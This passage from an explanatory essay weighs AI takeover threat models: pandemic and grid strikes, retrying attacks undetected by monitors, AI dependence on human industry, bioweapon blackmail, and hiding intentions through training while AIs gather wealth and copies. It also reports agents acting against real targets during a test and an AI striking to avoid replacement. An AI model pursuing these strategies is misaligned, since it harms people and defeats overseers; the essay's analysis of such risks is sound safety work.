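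Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND considered the steps in the wrong order. An AI could take control first and kill people later at its own pace, perhaps by forcing some of them to act against the rest. This is a fair objection to using RAND's results as a guide to takeover, because an AI can take over without killing everyone, or even anyone. However, the objection does not support the idea of a narrow strike, because it starts after the AI has gained control, which on this view is the hard part.

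### Could defences keep up?

RAND's scenarios mostly include today's defences, but a world with much stronger AI might have much stronger defences too. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to a widely read scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, shortly after medicine has cured cancer. Buterin finds it odd that medicine would advance so far while defences against disease do not improve.

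He roughly estimates that better ventilation and air cleaning might cut transmission fourfold, tests that told people of an infection within hours another threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the reduction would bring that number down to about one or less, and outbreaks would die out.

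The calculation depends on nearly everyone having the defences. If better air reached only half of the places where people infect one another, airborne transmission would fall by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, and the total reduction would be about sevenfold, too little to stop measles. Defence on this scale is a case of broad provision, because it means fitting and maintaining equipment in millions of different buildings. The defender's job is therefore much broader than the attacker's. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) looked for physical measures to protect civilians from especially difficult biological threats, and they warn that advances in biology may also lower the barriers to an attack.

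Buterin argues that an AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. He does not claim that people would win easily, and he states three conditions: local authorities must run physical security without all depending on the same AI, the attacking AI must be unable to hack every region's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

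In a discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that these conditions would probably not hold, because in the scenario nobody learns how to make AI loyal to people. Another commenter, Abram Demski, added that the defensive technologies would come from AI systems, which could supply poor versions or none. Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time, since governments had not built them quickly even after Covid-19.

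Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasting and strategy, was more hopeful. He suggested that staff at an AI company could ask their AI and a group of human experts for separate lists of the 50 best defences, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo answered that the staff would never agree on what the omission meant. He also feared that a six-month lead would be enough for the attacker, but Davidson thought six months mattered little when either side would need years to roll out physical equipment. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict might look more like a messy war than the clean strike in his scenario.

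Kokotajlo's reply succeeds only if the AI, before attacking, has already won the trust of its developer and the government, helped build the defences, and faces no strong rival that people can rely on. Releasing the pathogen might then be a small technical act, but the AI would have reached the position to do it by accumulating resources. If the AI instead started with a laboratory account and a stolen budget, it would not control the defences Buterin describes, and his argument would be much stronger.

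### Attacks on power and computer networks

An attack on infrastructure looks easier to keep narrow, since much of the work happens inside computers, where AI systems are already strong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

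By May, AISI's best result on the same simulation was 6 out of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The same model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete by itself was doubling every 8 months. It revised that figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models exceeded both trends.

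The simulations were easier than a real attack because they had no active defenders or security monitoring, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that a model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in reality. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' objection that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, and no catastrophe followed. The lack of a catastrophe is good evidence against the most alarming predictions about misuse, but weaker evidence about an AI that chooses when to strike. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

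Attacking a power grid takes more than breaking into a network, and successful attacks have had brief effects. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months inside the electricity companies' networks. Engineers restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. A second attack a year later cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour.

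Physical damage to a power grid lasts longer than the effects of hacking. Gunfire at two substations in North Carolina in December 2022 left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for four days. The large transformers in a national grid can take more than a year to replace, so destroying many at once would be far worse than anything hackers have done. Yet Ukraine has kept a government, an army and a partly working grid, even though Russian missiles and drones have destroyed much of its generating capacity since 2022 and caused long blackouts and electricity rationing.

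The table applies the six-part yardstick to Yudkowsky's story and the two more conventional strikes.

| | Yudkowsky's strike | Engineered pandemic | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | One helper and a few suppliers | Uncertain; past programmes ranged from a small team to tens of thousands | A few hackers or AI copies for a brief outage |
| Variety of inputs | A few custom molecules | Materials, equipment and several kinds of expertise | Mostly access to computers |
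| Local knowledge | Almost none | Much hands-on skill | How each company's equipment works |
| Human cooperation | One person, unwittingly | Skilled staff, unless robots can do the work | Little, apart from mistakes by employees |
| Secrecy | Until the machines have spread | Through production and early spread | Months inside the networks |
| Upkeep afterwards | The machines provide it | The work of everyone who has died or fallen ill | Power for the AI's own computers |

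Disruption is easier than control because it requires only one essential part of a system to fail. A grid operator has to match supply to demand every second, send crews to broken lines and keep fuel arriving at the power stations. An attacker can disrupt the grid by opening a few hundred switches without doing any of that, but would not gain the ability to run it. Making people obey would also require something like a credible threat to repeat the attack, and that threat would fail once engineers had regained control of the switches.

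AI systems also run on the electricity that such an attack would cut. Data centres have batteries and backup generators, but most hold fuel for only a few days. An AI could try to spare the regions that house its own computers, but a selective attack needs much more local knowledge than a general one, and the regions that kept their power would be an obvious clue for investigators. People could also simply disconnect the suspect data centres.

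### Why undetected retries matter

Every plan in this section fails if any step fails. If a plan has ten steps and the AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the plan is about 35% (0.9^10), so even a very able system would probably fail.

Now suppose that the AI can try each step up to three times without anyone noticing the failures. It fails at a step only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The chance of completing all ten steps rises to 99%. To do as well with one try per step, the AI would have to cut its failure rate at each step from 10% to 0.1%.

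People could, of course, notice a failed try and stop the plan. The next table assumes that any failure they notice ends it.

| Chance that one try works | Tries allowed per step | Failures that people notice | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | Not relevant | 35% |
| 90% | 3 | None | 99% |
| 90% | 3 | One in five | 80% |
| 90% | 3 | Half | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | Not relevant | 0.1% |
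| 50% | 10 | None | 99% |

The ability to retry undetected matters as much as skill. A system that succeeds on half its tries but gets ten undetected tries at each step is about as likely to complete the step as one that succeeds on 90% of its tries and gets three.

These figures assume independence, meaning that the result of one try or step does not change the odds of another. Real failures are often linked. If an AI fails because it has a false belief about how some material behaves, a second try based on the same belief will also fail, as will one by another copy of the same model. In the extreme case, where all three tries at a step succeed or fail together, the extra tries add nothing and the overall chance of success stays at 35%. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, made repeated attempts that nobody recognised and still did not correct its mistakes. An AI that learns from each failure, however,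 would have better odds on the next try. Links between steps can also help. If one underlying ability decided the outcome of all ten steps, the overall chance of success with a single try at each would be 90%.

AISI's simulations show how much it can matter whether mistakes end an attack. If all 32 steps of the network attack were equally hard and independent, success in 3 of 10 attempts would imply that the model completed each step about 96% of the time, and success in 6 of 10 would imply about 98%. These rates count a step as completed even if the model first made mistakes and corrected them, since no alarm could end the attempt. The Decoder also reports that models got further when they had a larger budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On a monitored network, some of that extra activity would have increased the risk of discovery.

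People did notice an incident during AISI's own testing. The institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but an AI could try again in the time before discovery.

How many retries an AI gets depends on the kind of work. It can test computer code or a simulated molecule thousands of times in private. Laboratory work involves orders, deliveries and colleagues who may ask questions, and an intrusion into a live network leaves logs. The strike itself has to happen in the open. If each try had a 90% chance of success, and the AI had three undetected tries at each of the first nine steps but only one at the last, its overall chance would be 89%, nearly the same as its chance at the last step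 alone. Better monitoring of laboratories and networks could lower that overall chance by removing the earlier retries, even without making the AI less skilled.

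## What would AI systems still need after a strike?

Computers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and, every few years, new chips. People supply all of these now, so a strike that killed or scattered the workers would also cut off the AI's own supplies. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI stands for transformative AI) makes this argument against Yudkowsky's picture of everyone on Earth dying in the same second. In a society like today's, an AI would not win the conflict even if it killed everyone, because it would probably stop running.

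Electricity would fail first. A coal or gas plant stops when its fuel runs out or a part breaks, and the grid could collapse within days if nobody balanced it. Cooling pumps and fans might last months. The processors could last years, but they are the hardest part to replace.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence, a self-sufficient AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to run power stations and repair data centres, and later to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch them into chips. Cotra argues that AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy themselves too. She also thinks AIs could control the world while still relying on people for physical work, so a takeover would require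 self-sufficiency only if it killed everyone.

### The chip supply chain

Silicon for chips has to be extremely pure, so manufacturers melt it in crucibles made of very pure quartz. Most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane in September 2024 closed the mines for some weeks. A handful of companies, mostly in East Asia, grow the silicon into crystals and slice them into wafers.

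A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine has about 100,000 parts. It makes the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of molten tin droplets every second, and guides it with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, in factories called fabs. The blogger dnhkng, in *Why UBI Isn't Enough for Humans or ASI*, puts the cost of a fab at $20–40 billion. AI processors also need stacks of fast memory, and three companies make almost all of them.

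An AI with all the machines and manuals might still be unable to restart the chip supply chain. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the fabs working, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. His estimate is a guess, but it fits the trouble Soviet weapons plants had copying one another's work.

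Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because making more chips would be profitable, and she expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error. If she is right, AI systems would have much of the tacit knowledge before any strike, but only because people had helped them acquire it.

### How fast would a stock of processors shrink?

Public failure rates for processors come mostly from large training runs. Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, and Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty processors caused 148 of these, and faults in their memory caused another 72. At that combined rate, about 9% of processors would fail each year, a figure the market research firm TrendForce also reports.

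Suppose AI systems start with 100,000 processors and lose 9% of those remaining each year. Half are gone in a little over seven years, and about 39,000 are left after ten (100,000 × 0.91^10).

Other sources give higher rates. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, or about 17.5% a year. This matches Meta's total of one interruption every three hours, which includes problems with cables and network switches. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM. The table applies these rates to the same 100,000 processors, along with an assumed 1% for hardware that an AI treats very carefully.

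| Basis for the rate | Loss per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed careful use | 1% | 95,000 | 90,000 |
| Processor and memory faults at Meta | 9% | 62,000 | 39,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 17.5% | 38,000 | 15,000 |
| IBM's lower rate, 2% a month | 21.5% | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| IBM's higher rate, 5% a month | 46% | 4,600 | 200 |

The measured rates probably overstate permanent losses, since a failed machine may work again after a restart or a repair. But many of IBM's failures needed repair by the vendor, which might not exist after a strike. Meta's rate comes from less than two months of heavy use, so it is a poor guide to how processors age.

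To survive, AI systems would have to keep replacing processors that fail. If they had 100,000 processors and 9% failed each year, they would need 9,000 new ones in the first year to maintain that number. A plant that made only 900 a year could eventually sustain 10,000 processors, because 9% of 10,000 is 900. The AI systems would also have to replace pumps, batteries, robot joints and everything else that wears out, because running out of any essential part could stop the whole system.

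### Byrnes's reply: rebuild from scrap

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that a few machines could survive and rebuild. In an online exchange, he imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots collect chips and panels from houses and data centres to run more copies of the AI, and build further robots from scrap. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and Byrnes expects chips to last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He accepts that the AI would need a long time to learn to make its own chips, but no humans would be left to impose a deadline.

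Byrnes also thinks a chip industry could be much simpler than today's, which companies have optimised for cost. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws the circuit with a beam of electrons instead of projecting it with light. It can produce finer detail than EUV, and he says the machines are far easier to build, but they are too slow for commercial mass production. An AI with no competitors could make up for their slowness by filling warehouses with them.

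Byrnes's opponent in the exchange had argued that power stations would fail within weeks, but conceded that an AI with its own solar panels could rebuild, slowly and painfully. The supply of chips also supports Byrnes's position. If 9% of a population of 10,000 processors failed each year, 900 would need replacing, so a stock of a million salvaged processors would probably deteriorate in storage before it was used up.

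The power supply is harder to judge, because it depends on how much hardware a capable AI needs. An H100 processor draws up to 700 watts. A 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so one processor needs about nine panels, plus batteries. But a very large model does not fit on one processor. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman considers an 80-terabyte model, at a time when leading chips had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. Even with 160 gigabytes per chip, that model would need at least 500 processors and about 4,500 panels. Shulman expects that AIs could fit many of their abilities into smaller models, which would need fewer processors and panels.

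The robots are the least certain part of Byrnes's scenario. He points out that students have built $20,000 machines that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by 2026 the Chinese firm Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Salvaging a data centre is harder than either job, because the work varies more and a mistake can destroy a part that nobody can replace.

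Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits robots most. Lee emphasizes the hardware, since robot hands lack a human hand's sense of touch and an elbow motor may wear out after a week. Cotra thinks the AI controlling them is the bigger limitation. Byrnes assumes a highly intelligent AI, which could get much more out of today's robots if Cotra is right. If Lee is right, intelligence would help less, because two robots that break down every week and take two weeks to repair would soon both be broken.

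### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated how quickly an economy could grow if robots replaced all workers and all output went into building more machines. He used American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together without any running short of supplies.

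With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years including construction delays. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, similarly estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology.

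At that speed a 9% failure rate would hardly matter, and two robots could become more than 10 million in 23 years. But Binder's method assumes that every industry can grow or shrink in proportion. That is reasonable for a national economy, which already has every industry, but not for two robots in an empty city, because they would need a whole lithography machine to make any chips at all. Until the survivors could make every essential part themselves, they would depend on salvaged parts and the yearly doubling would not apply.

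Even an intact economy would grow slowly at first. In Binder's model of the transition from today's industry, overall production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Human workers are still in the factories throughout this period, perhaps in greater numbers than before during the early boom.

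An economy can also grow fast while still depending on people. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Such an economy would stop if the people died. Lee expects automation to follow this pattern, with machines doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

In their discussion, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when this dependence will end. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. Cotra guesses that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee accepts this, although nobody seems to have made a detailed count. Byrnes's scenario would need no such workforce, but it assumes robot skills that nobody has demonstrated. An AI that wanted better odds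 would have to arrange its support before the strike or leave people alive to provide it.

### Building the industrial base first

An AI could wait until machines no longer needed people. Shulman told Patel that it would not have to build the machines in secret. If AI systems had taken over the computers meant to monitor them, they could keep behaving well while companies and governments, satisfied with their behavior, built robots, factories and automated armies. The takeover might then require only that an automated army ignore an order.

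This removes most of the strike's difficulty, but preparing for it requires broad provision on the largest scale. Every industry the machines rely on has to run without people, including in places where few people work. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be present for the 1% of a job that a robot cannot do. The AI systems would not need to coordinate all of this themselves, because firms would do much of it for profit, as the wider American economy did when it supplied the Manhattan Project.

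However, they would have to hide their intentions for years. Shulman thinks this would be extremely hard while people still controlled training. Training pushes AI systems towards whatever people rate highly, so the conspirators would have to keep doing good work, even when asked for plans to suppress a robot rebellion. Each new model would also have to join the conspiracy or at least not expose it. Some AI systems might prefer to strike early, before developers replaced them with a newer generation.

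AI Impacts adds that a cautious AI would want to test whether it could run a fab or a power grid alone, and that people could detect such a test more easily than a hidden motive. This is a good safeguard against an AI working in secret, but it offers less protection if companies are already trying to run fabs without staff, because the tests would then be ordinary business.

### Keeping the workers alive

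A strike could instead disable governments and armies but spare the people who keep the machines running. The AI would not have to solve robotics first, but it would depend on tens of millions of workers who need food, housing and medicine, as do their families and the people who provide these things. The AI would therefore have to keep much of the ordinary economy going, or let people do so themselves.

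Technology might reduce how much willing help the AI needed. Lee imagines a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do, so that unskilled workers could replace skilled ones. He hopes they would refuse. Shulman argues that the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones are enough to watch everyone, and that an AI in control of a territory could crush any revolt.

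Surveillance is better at stopping a revolt than at getting skilled work out of people, because an engineer who deliberately leaves out an adjustment looks much like one who cannot find the fault. Still, the political scientist Peter Liberman found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal from industrial economies, as Germany did in western Europe during the Second World War. But Germany relied heavily on French officials and firms to run occupied France and keep production organised. An AI would need similar intermediaries in every country on the chip supply chain. AI Impacts considers this much harder than persuading or coercing a small group that the AI could choose for itself.

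Automation would gradually make coercion easier. Cotra points out that once AI systems depended on only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number of defectors or prisoners could be enough. She would like researchers to track how many people the AI industry needs. A steep fall would be a clear warning, even if robots could not yet do every job.

### Using the weapon only as a threat

Shulman also described a strategy in which the AI develops a pathogen that could kill most people but doesn't release it. The AI shows governments that it has the pathogen and demands that they leave it alone while it builds robots and factories that can survive without people. Governments could no longer safely destroy its data centres and would have to deal with it as they do with a nuclear power.

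Shulman expects the AI to offer rewards too. It could promise to treat people well, or give advanced technology to countries behind in AI in return for server farms and workers. In a harsher version, the AI releases a slow-acting pathogen and protects only those who surrender. Patel objected that a government should prefer to lose most of its population rather than lose power to an AI for good. Shulman answered that the government's leaders would weigh certain death now against an uncertain future, in which they might still catch up or the AI might keep its promises.

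The threat is less credible if the AI depends on the people it threatens, because carrying it out would also end the AI's support. Nuclear powers have a similar problem and still deter one another, so even a small chance that the AI would carry out its threat might be enough to deter people. Shulman adds that AI systems may not care about losing individual copies, since training constantly creates and destroys them. They might accept mutual destruction if some copies survived with a "seed", meaning equipment that could regrow industry by making parts faster than it lost them to decay. He calls this a very extreme technological demand. With today's technology, the seed would have to be very large and therefore hard to hide.

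Making the weapon could remain a narrow project, and after announcing the threat the AI would no longer have to hide it. But the AI would have to bargain with every government that could cut its power, and keep the threat credible until its industrial base was complete. On Binder's estimates, completing that base would take several years even with willing human help. Meanwhile, people would be developing treatments and looking for the weapon. Shulman himself says the threat would give the AI a lot of influence but would not be enough for a complete takeover.

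### AIs that do not need to survive

These workarounds matter only to an AI that wants something to continue after the strike. Shulman's AIs might not care about losing particular copies, but they would still need some copies and machines to remain. AI Impacts compares an AI with no such need to a person who commits murder-suicide, and thinks an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. But an AI might have other motives, such as obeying a group of people who wanted everyone dead or pursuing a goal that the deaths themselves fulfilled.

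The dependence argument offers no protection against an AI like that, so people would have to rely on their defences or on the strike being technically difficult. If neither stopped the strike, humanity could go extinct without an AI takeover.

An AI that did want to survive might still take the risk. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance of rebuilding after a strike, but only a 10% chance of getting what it wants if it waits, because it expects its developers to replace it with a model that has different goals. Striking is then the better bet, even though the AI will probably destroy itself. An AI might also strike because it overestimated its ability to run a power grid, which it could not easily test beforehand without people noticing.

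## What would takeover by economic accumulation require?

An AI that gains power by earning money can leave the power stations staffed and the chip factories open, so it avoids the main problem that follows a strike. But it needs time, and people could still stop it for most of that time.

Misaligned AI systems could plan a takeover by accumulation, cooperating to gather resources until they can overrule people. Accumulation could also lead to a loss of control that nobody intended, if competition pushes firms and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI.

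### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known account of the planned version in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He aims to show that a takeover would not need superintelligence. He assumes AI systems that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and supposes that for some reason they all cooperate against humanity. He argues that they would have the advantage because there would be so many of them.

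The number of AI copies that could run depends on how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it. Developers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year each. By his comparison, that is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces.

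The copies could then earn money by trading or inventing things, rent more computers, and find ways to run on less computing power. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies.

The AIs would be vulnerable because people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. They would need property that is safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might use lies, blackmail or a sincere promise of good treatment after the takeover to win over human allies, who would rent land and servers in their own names so that the authorities would see an ordinary business. Alternatively, the AIs could exploit security holes at the company that runs them and use its servers for their own plans while appearing to do profitable work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack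 many small countries.

Meanwhile, most of the copies would do their jobs. Karnofsky compares them to people before a revolution, who wait for a chance to win together rather than make hopeless attacks alone. He expects companies to do most of the work of multiplying AIs and putting them in charge of machines, because this is profitable.

One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single group could dominate. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power offers no protection if the AIs would rather side with one another than with their owners. His argument depends heavily on that condition. He says little about how hundreds of millions of copies would reach agreement, though he suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

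### How the figures compare with 2026

Karnofsky based both figures on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly from the human brain. He adjusted them for AI that arrives around 2036. His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure, the same total computing power would run about 30 million copies instead of 300 million.

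No publicly known model of 2025 or 2026 was trained with close to 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 2,000 times less, to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. By Karnofsky's method, the computing power used to train Grok 4 could run around 160,000 copies for a year, somewhat fewer than Google's workforce.

A second estimate starts from a company's total hardware, since large AI companies have more computers than they use to train any one model. An Nvidia H100 processor performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. A company with 100,000 of them could run up to a million copies at Karnofsky's rate, but far fewer in practice because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. AI companies do not normally publish how many copies they run, but both estimates fall well short of hundreds of millions. Neither estimate covers how much each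 copy could earn.

### How long would accumulation take?

Suppose AI systems hold a share *s* of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows faster than everyone else's by a continuous rate of *g* a year. The ratio of AI-held wealth to the rest starts at s/(1 − s) and is multiplied by e^(gt) after *t* years. The two are equal when that ratio reaches 1, which gives

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / g.

The table assumes total world wealth of about $500 trillion.

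| AI-held wealth at the start | g = 0.1 | g = 0.3 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ($5 trillion) | 46 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% ($500 billion) | 69 years | 23 years | 7 years |
| $100,000 | 223 years | 74 years | 22 years |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting sum. At g = 0.3, AI systems that started with 0.1% would hold less than a tenth of the world's wealth for nearly 16 of the 23 years. People would have a long time to react, but for most of that time the AI systems' share would look too small to worry about.

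Half of all wealth is also an arbitrary threshold. Governments could still confiscate the wealth of an AI that owned more than half, and a much smaller share might be enough for takeover if it included most of the world's chip factories.

*The Economics of p(doom)* projects that output in a fully automated economy would grow at up to the pace of computing power, historically 20–30% a year. If AI systems owned all the fast-growing assets and everything else grew by 3% a year, their share of wealth would rise from 0.1% to half in about 30 to 45 years. But if people owned the computers and robots, their wealth would grow just as fast and *g* would be close to zero. Rapid economic growth therefore shifts wealth to AI systems only if they earn higher returns than human investors do.

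### What would slow it down?

Taxes reduce *g* directly. Suppose AI-held assets return 35% a year and everything else returns 5%. A tax that took half of the AIs' returns would shrink the gap from 30 percentage points to 12.5 and lengthen the 23 years to 55. But the tax office would first have to know which assets belonged to AI systems, and the human allies Karnofsky describes would be there partly to hide this.

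Seizure threatens slow accumulation more than fast accumulation. If the authorities have a 5% chance each year of discovering a scheme and taking everything, the scheme has a 70% chance of lasting 7 years, a 31% chance of lasting 23 and a 3% chance of lasting 69. AI systems could reduce this risk by splitting their property among many unconnected owners. Seizures would then act like a 5% annual tax on the total, lengthening a 23-year accumulation to only about 28 years. But having more owners also means that more people might reveal the scheme.

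AI systems also cannot own property in their own names under current law, and a 2024 Utah law forbids the state's courts and agencies to treat AI as a legal person. Legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might allow someone to set up a firm, put an AI in charge through the founding agreement, and then leave the firm with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this. An AI that instead relies on a human to own property for it has no legal protection against that person. If the person decides to keep the money, the AI cannot sue without revealing the arrangement.

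Even without opposition, high returns are hard to sustain on large sums. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, perhaps the most successful in history, earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Its managers kept it to around $10 billion, or 0.002% of the world's wealth, and paid out the profits because its trades would have earned a lower return on a larger sum. An AI that reached such a limit would have to move from trading into factories, land and power stations, where growth is slower and ownership is easier to see. Competitors would be using AI too, which would narrow its advantage.

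### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A steady lead in growth is not the only possibility. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, because AI lets a country turn output into more labour, which makes more output. The simplest version of the model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and *k* sets the overall pace. The growth rate at any moment is proportional to the size of the economy, so the larger of two economies pulls away. Suppose one starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger produces 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

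Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as one bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers this plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The leader would also have to make everything it used to import, including chip-making machines, but Forethought thinks a country might accept a temporary threefold fall in output to gain lasting dominance.

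The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader. Each American firm would have reason to sell its technology abroad, and German factories would build robots on the advice of American AI. The government would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected less leakage, since few or no humans would know the secrets once AI did the research. The commenter thought even a small nation with a head start could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

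A single company would find it harder. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that buys $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before rivals catch up. To overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else, its machines would have to double in number every month (2^9 = 512). At the yearly doubling that Forethought thinks is more likely at first, this would take about nine years.

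But the copying that holds back a leading country might help AI systems. If the same model advised factories in Germany, Brazil and Japan, no country would outgrow the others, but copies of that model would have influence in all of them. Humans would still own the factories, and the AI would have to turn its influence as an adviser into control.

### What AI agents have managed in business

A planned takeover by economic accumulation needs AI agents that can make money. Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs have tested this ability since 2025 by letting agents run small businesses.

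Their first was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude that they called Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money* describes how the agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialty foods. But it lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

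Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The business set up vending machines in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Making the agent follow procedures helped most. For example, it had to look up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive, and this worked less well. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic noted that both ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. The agents were also ready to sign a contract for future onion deliveries until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Wall Street Journal journalists, whom Anthropic let test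 the system, persuaded it to give away its stock.

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where the agent Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. By September, $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. One employee told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store." The agent repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

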